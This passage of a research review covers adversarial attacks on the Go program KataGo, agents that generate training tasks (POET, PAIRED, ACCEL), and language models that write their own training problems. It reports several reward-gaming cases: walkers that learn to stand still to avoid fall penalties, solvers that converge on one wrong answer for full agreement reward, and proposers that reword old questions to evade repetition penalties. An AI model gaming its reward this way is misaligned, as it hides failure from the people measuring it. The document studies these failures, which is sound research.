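Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker from an early version of the original adversary, without using any of the intermediate defenders. Its training used less than 5% as much computation as the defender's, and it beat the final defender with another cyclic attack. The defence did help against this attacker when the program searched more, and at 4,096 search steps the attacker won only 4% of games. Cliff and Miller's method would have made the original training look like a success, because with at least a little search each defender could usually beat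 every attacker so far, and the attackers did well against earlier defenders.

Some of the defenders had also looked safer than they were. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did relatively badly against the defenders they had trained against. The ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat those defenders too, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck.

The third defence tested whether the type of neural network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that it learns a local rule for deciding whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. With a lot of search, it reached the level of top human players.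 It still lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it, and most of its games to a retrained version.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) got better results with a network that mixes the two types. The attack succeeded 24% of the time against the mixed network, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional one. But they measured this on 24 existing games, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack is easy. The harder test would be to train an attacker against the mixed network.

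### Why self-play missed the flaw

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that practises only against an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may have little reason to explore, and may settle on a way of judging groups that works in nearly all its games. If KataGo misjudges a ring of stones as safe, its copy does too and doesn't try to capture it. Neither then loses a game because of the mistake, so training doesn't correct it, even as KataGo becomes superhuman at the rest of the game.

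Self-play probably isn't the whole explanation. The networks that Ju and colleagues tested had learned from a million human games, and the convolutional one was still vulnerable. Large rings are presumably rare in strong human games as well. In both cases, the network learned from players who seldom or never tested this weakness.

Self-play therefore tests a program only for weaknesses that its training opponents can find. It is good at removing those, and Wang and colleagues expected the easily discovered ones to be gone already. They knew of nobody who had exploited the flaws they found before, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. Years of wins against strong players who play normally are poor evidence of how a program will do against someone who plays unusually.

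The newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and newer versions may be more robust. But in August 2026, the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can still beat top Go programs by "playing dumb", making messy moves that the program passively follows until it loses (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He added that this can work even after giving the program nine stones, but that was a remark, not a test.

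Tseng and colleagues suggest that larger and more varied collections of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. They also think that policy-space response oracles or the method behind DeepNash might discover cyclic attacks during training and remove the weakness, but they didn't try either on Go.

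## Agents that design tasks for other agents

Baker and colleagues doubted that their hide-and-seek agents would get past the sixth phase unless the arena changed. In a fixed game, rivals can set each other only the challenges that the rules and objects allow. Some researchers have therefore built systems that also generate the tasks, such as mazes, obstacle courses or road traffic. Hillis's evolving tests for sorting networks were an early example. The main difficulty is choosing the designer's goal, because agents learn little from tasks or opponents that are far too easy or far too hard.

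### Setting a task by doing it

One way to make sure a task is possible is to have another agent do it first. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) gives one agent two separate policies, Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and stops, then Bob must undo the result or, if the environment can be reset to its starting state, repeat it. For example, if Alice turns on a light and opens a door, Bob may have to turn off the light and close the door.

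Leaving out a scaling factor, the rewards are

$$R_A = \max(0,\ t_B - t_A), \qquad R_B = -t_B,$$

where $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the numbers of steps Alice and Bob take. If Bob fails, $t_B$ is all the time that Alice left. Suppose an episode lasts 80 steps. If Alice takes 10 steps and Bob also needs 10, Alice earns nothing. If Bob fails, $t_B$ is 70 and Alice earns 60. A task that takes Alice 30 steps and defeats Bob earns only 20. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob can't yet do, and has to find another once Bob learns it.

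The researchers mixed this practice with episodes of a separate target task that only Bob performed. In a maze with a light switch, a key switch and a door, Alice at first touched nothing, then one object, and later two or three. Bob learned to reach a flag behind the door much faster than an agent that practised only the target task. Alice's learning also mattered. In a corridor with 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later held Bob back, because it never set long journeys. Asymmetric self-play also sped up learning in a StarCraft army-building exercise, and it roughly matched specialised exploration methods on two simulated control tasks.

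These comparisons count only the target episodes, not the practice with Alice, so they don't show that the method reduces total computation. The method also helped less when Bob learned habits in practice that didn't suit the target task. In the maze, the target task always began with the light off. When only 30% of practice episodes began that way, undoing Alice's actions still prepared Bob well, but repeating them didn't.

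### Obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

In asymmetric self-play, Alice can only rearrange an existing world. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) evolved the worlds themselves, which were obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground for simulated two-legged walkers. To solve a course, a walker had to reach the end with at least 230 points, and it lost 100 points if it fell.

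POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, then repeats four steps:

1. It copies courses whose walkers score at least 200 and makes random changes, such as wider gaps or higher stumps.
2. It tests each new course with the walker that would start there. A score below 50 means the course is too hard for now, and a score above 300 means it is too easy. POET discards both kinds and favours novel courses among the rest. When the population is full, the oldest courses make way.
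3. Each walker trains on its own course.
4. From time to time, POET tries the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Transfers between courses were essential. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to move along without fully standing up. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it stumbled until it learned to stand and jump. POET then moved this upright walker back to the flat course. After the same amount of training there, the upright gait scored 349 and the old one 309. In a control run without transfers, the original walker still didn't stand up after 3,000 more rounds of training. With transfers switched off throughout, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category.

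Wang and colleagues also tested whether a walker could learn POET's courses directly. They used the same learning method to train new walkers on each of three courses that POET had solved, with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the required 230. These walkers learned to stand still in front of an obstacle until time ran out, because that avoided the penalty for falling.

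In a stronger comparison, a walker trained on flat ground and then on gradually harder obstacles that approached a chosen course. It received as many training steps as POET had spent on the line of courses leading to that target. This training often succeeded on the easiest of three categories of difficult courses but fell short on the two harder ones. A walker sometimes needs a skill that is easier to learn on a course away from the direct path, as the upright gait shows.

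Both comparisons are biased towards POET because all the targets came from courses it had solved, so they can't show whether gradual training could solve courses that POET never reached. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET isn't guaranteed to reach a course chosen in advance. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, and the courses varied in only five features, each with a maximum value. The follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledges that the original still had trouble balancing creativity and optimisation.

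### Why a hostile designer builds impossible mazes

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points suit one particular walker. A more general rule could reward the designer whenever the learner does badly, as in an ordinary zero-sum game, but the designer could then get the best possible score by walling off the goal. The learner would learn nothing because every route would fail. Placing blocks at random avoids this incentive, but random blocks rarely form anything like a maze.

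Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, dealt with this by adding a second solver. In their method, PAIRED, a designer places the walls, the goal and the starting point, and two agents try the maze. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train, and the antagonist is on the designer's side. The designer and the antagonist both earn

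$$\text{regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist}),$$

where $U$ is an agent's score, and the protagonist loses the same amount. Regret here means the gap on a single task between the best achievable score and the learner's own. Because nobody knows the best achievable score, the antagonist's score stands in for it.

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Hostile designer's reward | Regret |
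|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

A designer that loses a point for every point scored by the protagonist, the agent being trained, does best by building an impossible maze. If the designer is instead rewarded for regret, the gap between the protagonist's score and the best achievable score, it gains only from a maze that is hard but solvable.

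Regret is also higher for tasks that are only slightly too hard for the protagonist, provided quick solutions score more than slow ones. Suppose the protagonist fails two mazes, while the antagonist scores 0.9 on the short one and 0.6 on the long one. The designer gets a higher reward for the short maze. As the protagonist learns to solve such mazes, the designer has to look for harder ones.

Dennis and colleagues prove that if the three agents reach an equilibrium in which the designer and antagonist jointly play a best response, the protagonist's policy minimizes its largest regret on any task. At such an equilibrium, the protagonist also solves every solvable task, provided that some policy can do so and that success and failure have clearly separate rewards. Training may never reach this equilibrium, so the experiments matter more than the proofs.

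The researchers tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed. On one called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained by a hostile designer and none for those trained on random layouts. On another, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none. In a separate test, an adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there once a hostile adversary could use its full strength, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task possible.

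The antagonist stands in for the best possible player, but it is still learning too. If neither agent can yet solve a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero and the designer gets no reward for building it. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) describes a different failure in car racing, where PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The designer earned its reward from accidental differences between the two drivers, even though they could learn little from the tracks.

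A hostile designer can still be useful if the rules limit what it can build. Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, trained an attacker to create enemy units for a team of four defenders to fight. The attacker chose each unit's lane, health, speed and other traits, but had limited energy, and powerful units used far more of it than weak ones. After 500 episodes, it placed a tough unit in front of a damaging one in 98% of games and attacked on both sides at once in 94%. The defenders spread out to meet separate threats in 93% of games.

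Hill then trained each side against an opponent that acted at random. The attacker's two tactics appeared in only 21% and 14% of games, and the defenders' in 13%. This is fairly direct evidence that the tactics depended on both sides learning. It doesn't show whether defenders who use these tactics would do better against an unfamiliar attacker.

### Finding levels instead of building them

Training a designer is difficult because it places many blocks before learning whether the resulting level is any good. Prioritised level replay replaces the designer with a program that generates random levels, such as individual mazes or race tracks, and estimates the learner's regret on each. The program stores the levels with the highest estimates and reuses them for training. Jiang's thesis includes a stricter version in which the learner trains only on stored levels and is tested on the random ones.

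Complicated levels seldom appear by chance, and levels that suit a learner become harder to find as it improves. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced ACCEL, a method that makes small changes, such as adding or removing a piece of wall, to levels that already have high regret. It stores an edited level if its estimated regret is also high. ACCEL began with empty rooms and built up to elaborate mazes. Its agents solved nearly all of a set of test mazes, while agents trained with prioritised level replay solved less than 80%.

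ACCEL also reached about the same complexity as POET on the walker's obstacle courses, using less than 0.05% of POET's environment interactions and a single graphics processor. Much of the reduction comes from training one general agent instead of a separate specialist for each course.

DeepMind varied the supply of tasks on a larger scale in XLand, a simulated 3D space that combines generated worlds with multiplayer games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes training successive generations of agents there, each learning at first from the best agent of the previous generation. The final agents failed outright on only a small percentage of the held-out tasks, and people can't do those tasks either. DeepMind revised its measure of general ability as the agents improved, which makes progress between generations harder to judge than on a fixed scale.

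### When high-regret tasks teach nothing

Regret rules out tasks that no agent can solve, but some tasks are impossible only for an agent that lacks the necessary information. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which the learner pulls one of 64 levers. The right lever earns 1 and any other loses 1. The designer can reveal or hide which lever is right, and hiding it multiplies the rewards by ten.

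With the answer hidden, a learner can only guess, and it earns 10 × (1/64 − 63/64), or about −9.7, on average. A policy that always pulled the right lever would earn 10, so the learner's regret is about 19.7. With the answer shown, regret can't exceed 2. A designer that maximises regret will therefore always hide the answer, even though the learner is already doing as well as it can. In the experiment, a learner trained by such a designer still guessed when the answer was shown.

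The same thing happened with mazes. In some, the goal lay to the left or right of a junction and the learner could not tell which. Even when the researchers gave prioritised level replay exact regret values, it trained the learner almost entirely on these mazes, and the learner did poorly on ordinary ones. Simulated walking robots also failed to learn to walk when training could instead use a task that required guessing a hidden action.

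The proposed remedy, ReMiDi, works in stages. The learner first trains on the highest-regret tasks for long enough that it should have stopped improving. The designer must then choose tasks that the learner can tell apart from the earlier ones, and the learner keeps its old behaviour wherever new and earlier tasks look the same. In the lever game, the second stage consists of tasks with the answer shown, and the learner solves them perfectly. ReMiDi depends on knowing which situations look alike, which is often hard to establish outside a small test.

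Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to produce the problem and acknowledge that it caused little trouble in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every task. Another is that the methods in use don't measure regret very accurately.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined how inaccurate those measurements are. They collected 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly across a trained agent's success rates from 0% to 100%. Of two common regret estimates, one rose slightly with the agent's success rate and did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn. The other was so noisy that it gave high priority to many levels the agent had already mastered. True regret worked well in settings simple enough for it to be calculated.

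One proposed method chooses levels by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the learner's success rate. The same quantity explains why an evenly matched opponent is useful, and one of AlphaStar's matchmaking rules also used it. The method tries the current agent on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest values. Half the training then uses these levels and half uses new random ones. The method beat prioritised level replay, ACCEL and purely random levels in four environments, including on each agent's worst levels. It requires many extra trials, which are practical only in a fast simulator, and it assumes that each attempt either succeeds or fails.

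The rule avoids the trap in the lever game, because a one-in-64 guess gives a value of only 0.015. But it wouldn't avoid the ambiguous junction, where a learner that picks a side at random succeeds half the time. A success rate alone doesn't distinguish luck from a half-learned skill, so the junction would get the highest possible value, 0.25, even though practice can't improve the result.

### Worlds and policies written as code

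The designers described so far mostly adjust a fixed list of features, such as the positions of walls or the width of gaps. A language model can rewrite the program that defines the environment, and other researchers have used such models to write text problems for training. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, had GPT-5.2 write both the environments and the policies that act in them, as Python programs. The method adapts policy-space response oracles, with environments as one player's strategies and policies as the other's:

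1. The language model writes several variations on an existing policy, and COvolve keeps the one that does best in the newest environment.
2. From the results of every policy in every environment so far, COvolve computes the mixture of policies with the highest success rate in its worst environment.
3. The language model writes several variations on the newest environment, and COvolve keeps the one where this mixture does worst.

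The mixture is meant to prevent forgetting. Suppose an old policy succeeds 100% of the time in an old maze and 20% in a new one, while a new policy succeeds 40% and 80% of the time. Choosing the old policy for a third of all episodes, instead of always using the new one, raises success in the old maze from 40% to 60% and lowers it in the new maze from 80% to 60%. This improves the worst case, but the average over the two mazes in this example stays at 60%. Each episode uses only one policy, so the mixture doesn't combine their skills.

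Sygkounas and colleagues tested COvolve on grid mazes with locked doors and keys, on navigation around obstacles in a flat arena, and on urban driving in the CARLA simulator. The mazes grew from empty rooms to layouts where the agent had to collect several keys in the right order, and the driving environments from empty roads to dense traffic with abrupt braking and pedestrians. The newest policies tended to do worse in earlier environments, and the equilibrium mixture reduced this loss. In the main maze run, though, the newest policy had the best average over all the mazes, so the mixture had less forgetting to prevent.

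The researchers also tested the policies in standard environments that hadn't appeared during training. The scores below are averages over two runs, and the maximum score is 1.

| Test environment | Newest policy | Equal mixture | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a key and a door | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
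| Driving in a second town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The equilibrium mixture did better than the newest policy only in driving, where the gap was 0.09, and two runs are too few to be confident in a gap that size. The maze tests couldn't show a difference between the two because the test mazes were much simpler than the ones COvolve had produced. The equal mixture did badly in every test, probably because it kept using early policies that had never faced anything difficult.

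The intermediate environments seemed to matter. When the language model had to write a policy directly for the hardest environment in each domain, it failed to produce a good one even after repeated revisions. This test resembles POET's comparison with direct training and has the same bias, since the hardest environments came from COvolve's own runs. The language model's existing knowledge also contributed. The best maze policy was a planner built on A*, a textbook method for finding short routes, so COvolve mainly had to get the model to apply route planning correctly to keys and doors, rather than discover it.

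COvolve's designer aims only to make the policies fail, which makes it the kind of adversary that Dennis and colleagues warned about. Hand-written checks stop it from producing unsolvable environments, and Sygkounas and colleagues suggest using regret instead in future work. The prompts fix the objective in each domain and rule out some kinds of change, such as adding keys to the flat arena. Within those limits the designer selects for difficulty alone, whereas some other systems have a language model judge which tasks are interesting. Each run creates its own set of environments, so the researchers couldn't average results across runs. They based their main findings on one run and used a second for comparison.

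## Language models that write their own training problems

In COvolve, a language model wrote the mazes and driving scenes, but training never changed that model. Other systems also train the model that writes the problems. One copy of a language model, the proposer, writes problems, and another, the solver, learns to solve them. In principle the pair needs no human-written exercises, but the solver often stops improving after a few rounds. Several studies from 2026 try to explain why.

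### The loop

A round usually goes like this:

1. The proposer writes a problem, such as a short program whose output the solver must predict.
2. The solver attempts the problem several times, often eight or ten. Its answers vary because a language model picks its words partly at random.
3. The share of correct attempts gives an estimate of the solve rate.
4. Training makes the solver's correct attempts more likely, and it rewards the proposer if the problem had a suitable difficulty.

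The solver learns nothing from a problem when its attempts all succeed or all fail, as with a badly matched opponent in a game.

Two systems from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, define suitable difficulty differently. Absolute Zero uses one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer earns $1-p$, where $p$ is the solve rate, but nothing for a problem the solver never solves. R-Zero trains two copies of a model in turn and has no way to check answers, so it uses $s$, the share of attempts that give the most common answer. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the R-Zero proposer's reward as $\min(s, 1-s)$ minus a penalty for repetitive questions.

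| Value of $p$ or $s$ | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The rewards in Absolute Zero and R-Zero match when the share of correct attempts (for R-Zero, attempts that agree) is 0.5 or higher, and differ below that. Absolute Zero gives the highest reward to a problem that the solver gets right once in ten attempts, while R-Zero gives it to a problem on which half the attempts agree.

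The more important difference is in what they measure. Suppose the solver gets a problem wrong ten times out of ten. Absolute Zero pays nothing. R-Zero also pays nothing if all ten wrong answers are the same, but if only five of them are, it pays the maximum. (The zero in R-Zero's column can't actually occur, because at least one attempt always gives the most common answer.)

### Checked answers and majority answers

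Absolute Zero can measure correctness because its problems are programs, and running a program gives the answer. R-Zero uses mathematics questions in ordinary language and treats the solver's most common answer as the right one, both when rewarding the proposer and when training the solver.

Training a solver toward its own most common answer works well as long as its mistakes are spread across different wrong answers. But if the right answer is 15, and six of ten attempts give 12 while four give 15, training makes 12 more likely. The solver's answers then become more consistent but less often correct.

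A badly worded question can also split the solver's answers, and R-Zero then rewards it as if it were a hard one. Ambiguous junctions cause the same problem when mazes are chosen by success rate. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran a version of R-Zero in which the solver trained on the proposer's stated answers (*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*). Depending on the set-up, 56–81% of those answers were correct in the first iteration and about 32–39% in the last.

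SPIRAL (2025) replaces written problems with zero-sum text games, such as a simplified form of poker, which copies of a language model play against each other. The rules determine who wins, so the method is much closer to self-play in backgammon or Go. Dineen and colleagues think the difference matters because a game opponent must improve to stay challenging, whereas a proposer can cause wrong answers without understanding why a question is hard.

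### Gains on mathematics tests

Li and colleagues compare the three systems on seven mathematics benchmarks, ranging from grade-school to competition problems. The models are the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba.

| Training | Average score, 4 billion | Average score, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4 | 52.7 |
| SPIRAL | 47.0 | not reported |
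| R-Zero | 49.1 | 54.7 |

The size of such gains depends heavily on how researchers test the untrained model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 88% in tests by Li and colleagues, 73% in *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) and 64% in tests by Dineen and colleagues. After training with R-Zero, it scored 92%, 91% and 85%, so R-Zero seemed to add about 4, 18 or 22 points. Because the scores were closer together after training, part of the larger gains probably comes from learning to give answers in the form that the test expects.

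### Theorems, open-ended questions and whole environments

Zong and colleagues list later versions of the loop for tool use, web search, operating a computer and repairing software. Three systems from 2026 are worth describing in detail because their papers include fairly strong comparisons.

The first, self-guided self-play, proves theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to prove as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 theorems. For each theorem the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one, and the solver makes eight attempts at each. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores how relevant and how cleanly stated the new theorem is. The proposer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by $1-p$, but it is zero for theorems that the solver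 never proves and for the easiest 30% in the batch.

The solver was a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in Lean. A curve fitted to its progress levels off 7% higher than the curve for the best ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems. After 200 rounds, it had also proved more of them than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. This comparison favours the small model, which by then had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and learned from them. Stronger evidence comes from the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved in 4 million attempts. Self-guided self-play proved almost 10% of these, although it made 8 million attempts.

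*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) handles tasks with no single right answer, such as summaries and plans. The proposer writes a task from a Wikipedia document that the solver doesn't receive, so the solver has to search for the information. A frozen copy of the original model reads the document, writes a list of criteria and grades the solver's response against them. The proposer gets the highest reward when the average grade is 0.5.

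Kwan and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared them with the same models trained on about 9,000 curated prompts. A stronger outside model graded the final tests, which covered eight benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

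SCOPE performed roughly as well as training on the curated prompts, without using any of them. It also improved short factual answers by 8 to 14 points without training on that task.

In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes a whole environment as a Python program, for example a word-guessing game with its own rules, feedback and scoring. It also writes a hint. The solver plays with and without the hint, and the difference in score estimates regret, the quantity that PAIRED's maze designer maximised. The proposer's reward gives regret a weight of 0.4. The other 0.6 rewards environments that the solver wins 40–60% of the time.

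Liu and colleagues tested whether it helps for a model to keep writing new environments during training. They compared this with training on environments the same model had written in advance, and with training on RLVE, a collection of 400 human-built environments with adjustable difficulty. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles.

| Qwen3 model | Untrained | Written in advance | RLVE | SPADE |
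|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

Environments written in advance added only about a point, so a model's ability to write environments isn't enough on its own. Most of SPADE's gain was on puzzles that resemble its training games. On competition mathematics, it did slightly worse than RLVE at the two smaller model sizes. It did much better at 30 billion parameters, partly because RLVE lowered that model's mathematics performance. A version that wrote simulated tools and databases raised the largest model's score on one test of multi-step tool use from 62.0 to 75.9, but Liu and colleagues didn't retrain a fixed-environment baseline for that comparison.

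Even in SPADE, the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time in only about a third of the environments late in the main run. SPADE also depends on outside material, since the proposer reads sampled web pages, textbooks or code before it writes. The proposer also gets a record of earlier environments so that it can build on the difficult ones.

### Chasing a moving solver

R-Zero's gains shrank when Li and colleagues ran it for five iterations instead of the usual three. The 4-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 49.1 to 42.9, almost back to where it started. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell to 53.1, which is still above its starting score.

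Fan and colleagues blame the fact that the proposer aims at a moving target. In their model, a single number $\phi$ describes the solver's ability and another, $\tau$, describes a question's difficulty. The solver answers correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\phi-\tau)}},$$

which is one half when ability and difficulty are equal. The proposer tries to bring it as close to one half as possible.

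Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the questions have difficulty 0.4. The solver gets 40% of them right, so the proposer lowers the difficulty to 0.3, which raises that to 43%. Training then raises the solver's ability to 1, so the questions need to be harder. Because the proposer made them easier, the solver now gets 67% right, compared with 65% if the difficulty had stayed at 0.4.

Fan and colleagues prove that a small step by the proposer backfires in this way whenever the difficulty lies between the solver's old ability and its new one. Outside that range, the step still helps. The proposer can also correct itself in the next round, so the model is a better explanation for difficulty that lags or fluctuates than for a lasting decline.

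In a rerun of R-Zero, the fourth proposer's questions were easier than the third's for every version of the solver, and the fifth's were harder again. In a steady curriculum, each proposer's questions would be harder than the previous one's.

Their system, DARC, trains the proposer and the solver separately. The proposer first learns to write questions from documents at three difficulty levels, where a fixed solver should answer correctly 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. The proposer then stops learning, and the solver trains on its questions from easy to hard. The training answers come from a majority vote over several answers by a copy of the solver that can read the source document.

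Across nine benchmarks, DARC scored 2.6 to 5.4 points higher than R-Zero, depending on the model, but R-Zero gets no documents. When Fan and colleagues ran SPICE, another self-play method, on the same documents as DARC, it scored only 2.0 to 2.4 points lower than DARC. Some of DARC's advantage over R-Zero therefore probably comes from the documents, not from separating the training.

### Different words, same problem

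Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the proposer keeps generating the same questions. R-Zero's repetition penalty counts only shared wording within the current batch. A proposer can avoid the penalty by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels, or by reusing a question from an earlier iteration. In R-Zero, the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%, while the measured penalty fell.

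R-Diverse, their modified version, has a language model translate each question into a short program with neutral variable names. It then penalises the proposer for questions whose programs resemble each other or those from any earlier iteration. Old questions also make up about 30% of the solver's training. Keeping old problems is meant to prevent circling, as archives of old opponents are in game training.

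With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving through all five iterations and reached a score of 52.6. Removing the memory lowered the score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing questions by their wording lowered it by 2.1. GPT-4o still judged 53% of the last questions to be repeats, so the method slowed the repetition but came nowhere near ending it.

Dineen and colleagues found that the proposer stagnates almost immediately. Between the first and second iterations of R-Zero, the solver's average agreement with itself on new questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 at 4 billion parameters and from 0.71 to 0.92 at 8 billion. The solver trains only on questions with agreement between 0.3 and 0.7, so most of the new ones were too easy to train on. By the end, only 6.4% of the larger proposer's questions fell in that range, though the usual measure of repeated wording had barely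 changed.

Vocabulary dropout blocks the proposer from using a random 15% or 25% of its vocabulary, redrawn for each batch, so that it can't settle on a fixed template. At 8 billion parameters, blocking 25% raised the solver's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 39.4 to 43.8. The untrained model scored 38.9, so plain R-Zero had added only half a point after five iterations. At 4 billion parameters, blocking 15% raised the average by a point, while blocking 25% lowered it by nearly two. Some of the individual scores are noisy.

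A separate test gives better evidence that the questions themselves had improved. Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from the 8-billion-parameter runs, kept those whose answers a stronger model could confirm, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each method's questions. The model averaged 41.3 with the vocabulary-dropout questions and 38.2 with R-Zero's. But vocabulary dropout made results worse when training paired an 8-billion-parameter proposer with a 4-billion-parameter solver.

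### Filtering what enters training

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated the choice of which problems enter training from how the system rewards answers to them. Other studies tend to change both together. The proposer wrote Python programs and the solver predicted their output. A filter admitted a program to training only if it ran and gave the same output twice.

The solver earned reward either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its own other attempts. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, with failure judged against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language with 15 operators, in which every valid program outputs exactly one integer. Before this training, the model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, scored about 14% on Python and 53% on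 the tiny language.

| Proposer judged by | Solver judged by | Python, filter | Python, no filter | Tiny language, filter | Tiny language, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| Claimed output | Real output | not run | 0.6% | not run | 58% |
| Real output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |

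Every combination improved with the filter and collapsed on Python without it. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned within about 200 steps to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned them full reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns of this general pattern, in which the parts of a training loop adapt to one another while performance by any independent standard stagnates or falls. Solvers rewarded for the real output failed because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output depended on arbitrary details that nobody can learn to predict, such as the order in which Python lists a set.

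Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is enough without the filter. But in the tiny language, solvers rewarded for the real output stayed near their starting score without it, because no program in that language is ambiguous. The filter runs the code, so it gave even the "agreement" runs an outside check on their problems, though not on their answers. The experiment shows that the loop needs problems with definite answers, and that in Python a reward can't supply them.

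Pu and colleagues then let a fraction of the failed programs through. With a 20% leak, the solver still scored 65% on predicting output, but with a 40% leak it scored 0.4%. Even at 40%, an average that included other tasks was still slightly above its starting value, which hid the damage. When a 5% leak was introduced after 150 clean steps, the score fell from 67% to 42% by step 450. However, a run with the same leak from the beginning finished at 67%, so some of that drop may be chance.

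They also report that, paradoxically, without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when its proposer was judged by real outputs. They think this is because clean, well-formed programs make it easier for the solver to reach a consensus. The faster collapse occurred on Python, but in the tiny language the solver with that proposer ended with the higher score.

### Where the explanations agree and conflict

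According to most of these studies, the solver's success rate is not enough to judge whether a problem is good. A proposer can reach the target rate with ambiguous programs, reworded old questions or needlessly complicated theorems.

Theorem proving is a useful check on the claim about filtering because Lean verifies every proof, which rules out false successes. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the proposer wrote more usable theorems than it had with the Guide, but eventually over 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". The solver's projected limit fell from 67.1% to 65.5%, a small difference given that the fit is uncertain by about 1.1 points. When they also stopped giving the proposer unproved theorems to work from, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Valid problems kept the loop from collapsing, but they had to be relevant to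 help with the target theorems.

A strict filter can also leave the solver with too few new problems. Late in Pu and colleagues' runs, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered training, and progress stopped once the solver had used up the stored ones. Loosening the filter didn't help. They suggest bringing in outside problems from time to time, which is close to what SCOPE, SPADE and DARC do with documents.

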